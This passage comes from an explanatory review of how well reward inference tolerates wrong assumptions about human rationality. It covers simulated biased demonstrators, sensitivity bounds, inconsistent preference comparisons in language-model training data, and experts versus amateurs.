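The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties in seven cells. One was optimal and five had biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers also made a noisy version of each. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan obtained. The table gives separate averages for the six original demonstrators and the six noisy ones.

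| Assumption about the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Near-optimal, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as an approximate planner. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum, versus about 87% for learned planners. But the table supports this only for demonstrators without noise. When demonstrators were noisy, a learned planner did far better than an exact planner based on the wrong assumption.

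When the researchers trained the planner and the reward together without starting from optimal planning, the inferred reward was worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, this version correctly predicted 72% of actions on grids with rearranged walls, the most of any method. The exact planner recovered the goal almost perfectly but predicted the fewest actions, 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good.

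### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people's choices can often reveal their values more clearly than perfectly rational people's choices do. A perfectly rational person always takes A, whether it is worth slightly more than B or much more. Someone with β = 1 takes A 52% of the time if it is worth 0.1 more and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more, so how often they mistakenly choose B shows how strongly they prefer A.

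Chan and colleagues simulated agents with several kinds of bias in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. An ideal observer who knew each agent's exact bias then inferred its reward. Every kind of bias but one, at some strength, made the agent's behaviour reveal more about its reward than optimal behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how agents weigh gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic under one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. The observer's average loss was 1.38 for the far-sighted drivers, about the same as guessing among four possibilities (ln 4 = 1.39). For the short-sighted drivers it was 0.69, the same as guessing between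 two (ln 2 = 0.69).

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent may take a small nearby reward because it never considers a larger one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the distant one.

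However, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing one form of short-sightedness with another was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness. All of this evidence comes from simulations, because researchers can't assign biases to real people or look up their true rewards.

### How much error inference can tolerate

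In the first table, every positive β ranks A above B. More generally, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that if people follow the Boltzmann formula with some positive β, an observer who assumes a different positive β will still rank all policies correctly, given unlimited data. No other error in the Boltzmann model is certain to preserve the whole ranking.

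Identifying only the best policies is easier. People's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best actions most often. This condition fails if people habitually choose the worse option. It also doesn't protect an observer who assumes that people are perfectly optimal, because that model allows for no mistakes.

Two later papers examined whether a small error in the model of human behaviour produces only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proved that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which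 is unlikely to happen in practice.

Their good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average divergence between the person's policy and the model),

where a larger c means that behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. If c = 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate the assumption.

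They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-optimal flying could put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers mixed more of the observed human behaviour into the model, the error fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the model was moving directly towards the policy that had generated the data, and real improvements to a model of human behaviour may not be so direct.

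Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. For any behavioural model that changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, even a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1. For example, at β = 1, someone who values A by 0.001 more than B chooses A 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time, so an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to mistake one for the other. This mistake matters little if the person is nearly indifferent, but a great deal if their choices are almost even because they can't tell which option is better.

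Skalse and Abate also showed that any error in the discount factor, which sets how much less people value later rewards, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. Suppose someone's discount factor is 0.90 per step, and let Φ assign an arbitrary number to each situation. Adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to s′ doesn't change the person's behaviour, because the additions cancel over a whole trajectory except for a term that depends on the starting point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour therefore identifies a reward only up to such additions, even when the observer knows exactly how the expert decides. At a discount factor of 0.95, the additions no longer cancel, and −0.05Φ(s′) remains at each step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the original reward. A similar problem arises if the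 observer is wrong about the effects of actions.

Hong and colleagues agree with Skalse and Abate that a nearly correct model can't guarantee a nearly correct reward in the worst case, but the two groups disagree about whether such cases should worry us. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best, and strong log-concavity also rules out different rewards producing identical behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, so those ambiguities remain. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards with very small values can be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

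Even when its assumptions hold, the optimistic guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues bound how far a wrong discount factor can shift the model's predictions. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.95, their bound on the divergence is 100. An observer who gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

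The number of things the reward could depend on probably matters most. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and small modelling errors did little harm. A neural network that can assign any reward to any situation is much closer to the case Skalse and Abate studied. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still one of those allowed.

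### When skill varies between choices

A wrong value of β preserves the ranking only if the same β applies to every choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studied cases where some differences are harder to notice than others. In the example below, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0.

| Comparison | Difference in value | β | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
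| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The better option wins most of the votes in every comparison, but the standard Bradley–Terry model, which uses the Boltzmann formula with one β for all pairs, ranks B above A. When each comparison is equally common, this model ranks options by their overall win rate, which is 60% for A and (40% + 88%)/2 = 64% for B, so more votes would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

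Developers use such comparisons to train language models, so the problem has practical consequences. When people are evenly split between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few people notice. Xing argues that subtle alignment failures are most likely to be errors of this sort.

A simple calculation can detect some of these cases. With one scale of value and one β, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the example, they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models' answers, Xing found loops whose sums differed from zero by more than chance would explain. Voters with different tastes could also cause such loops, so this doesn't prove that attention was responsible. Comparisons can also pass the test and still give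 the wrong values, for example if voters consistently favor a familiar format.

Less attentive judges also need to make more comparisons. When β is small, the number needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1/β², so judges whose β is a fifth as high would need about 25 times as many.

### Experts and amateurs who want different things

Real records often combine these problems. If experts compared B with C in Xing's example and amateurs compared the other two pairs, their judgments could produce the wrong ranking even though both groups agreed on what was valuable.

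Skill can also change which choice is sensible. Suppose a complicated dish is worth 3 to everyone if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a simple dish is always worth 2. An expert who succeeds 90% of the time expects 2.7 from the complicated dish and should cook it. An amateur who succeeds 40% of the time expects 1.2 and should cook the simple one. They have the same goal and both choose correctly, but an observer who assumes the amateur cooks as well as the expert will conclude that the amateur prefers simple food or makes bad decisions.

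The amateur may really want something else, such as more time with the guests. People who love elaborate cooking are also more likely to become chefs, so experts may have had different values from other people before they acquired any skill. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs, constraints and selection effects that the model leaves out.

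Assumptions about skill also affect how much each group's preferences seem to count. Suppose an expert with β = 5 chooses A 70% of the time, and an amateur with β = 1 chooses B 70% of the time. If an observer uses β = 1 for both, their preferences cancel out. With the correct values, the expert prefers A by 0.17 and the amateur prefers B by 0.85, so B is better on average by 0.34. This average assumes that we can compare different people's values, and we can't infer from behaviour whose values should count. A language model that infers values from such records also makes an assumption about how rational people are, and if it overestimates this, it will tend to underestimate how much they care.

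None of the experiments above inferred values from experts and amateurs who were known to want different things. Until someone does this, it is safer to fit separate goals and skills for each group than to treat amateurs as noisy experts. Tasks with assigned goals can help distinguish differences in goals from differences in skill. If amateurs cook simple food even when a judge rewards only elaborate dishes, lack of skill is a more likely explanation than a difference in taste.

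### Checking which conclusions survive

The first decision is whether the inferred values need to match the person's real ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward used only to imitate someone doesn't have to match that person's real intentions. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16% to 24%. That improvement doesn't show that the model correctly inferred why people choose their routes.

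If the values do have to be true, researchers should repeat the analysis under several assumptions about skill. Trying a range of positive values of β is a good start, but a single positive β can't change the ranking. The alternatives should therefore include a different β for each group and each kind of comparison, and a negative β wherever choices might come from habit. Other kinds of error, such as short-sightedness or false beliefs, are also worth trying, as are other assumptions about discounting and about what each person can do.

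Like any method that estimates goals and skill together, this one should also be able to recover known goals, and the test should include both experts and amateurs. A simple version of the test is to add a known penalty or reward to one option. This also gives an estimate of β for each group, though skill on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

The results should be reported conclusion by conclusion, because some conclusions need much weaker assumptions than others.

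| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The person prefers A to B, based on direct choices between them | A positive β, and no habit or default that favours either option |
| A ranks above B, based on a mixture of comparisons | The same positive β in every comparison |
| The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C | The same positive β in every comparison |
| A is worth more than its price, or amateurs care more than experts | A good estimate of β itself |
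| A particular policy will be best after circumstances change | Correct assumptions about beliefs, abilities and discounting as well |

One study can contain several of these kinds of conclusion. Rawat and Rust describe work in which economists inferred Danes' preferences about cars from choices made under a very high tax on new cars. The economists predicted that lowering this tax and raising the tax on petrol would increase total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most citizens better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, researchers could check the first two predictions directly. The third would still depend on how well people's car choices reflect what is good for them, so researchers should state the range of assumptions about skill under which it holds.
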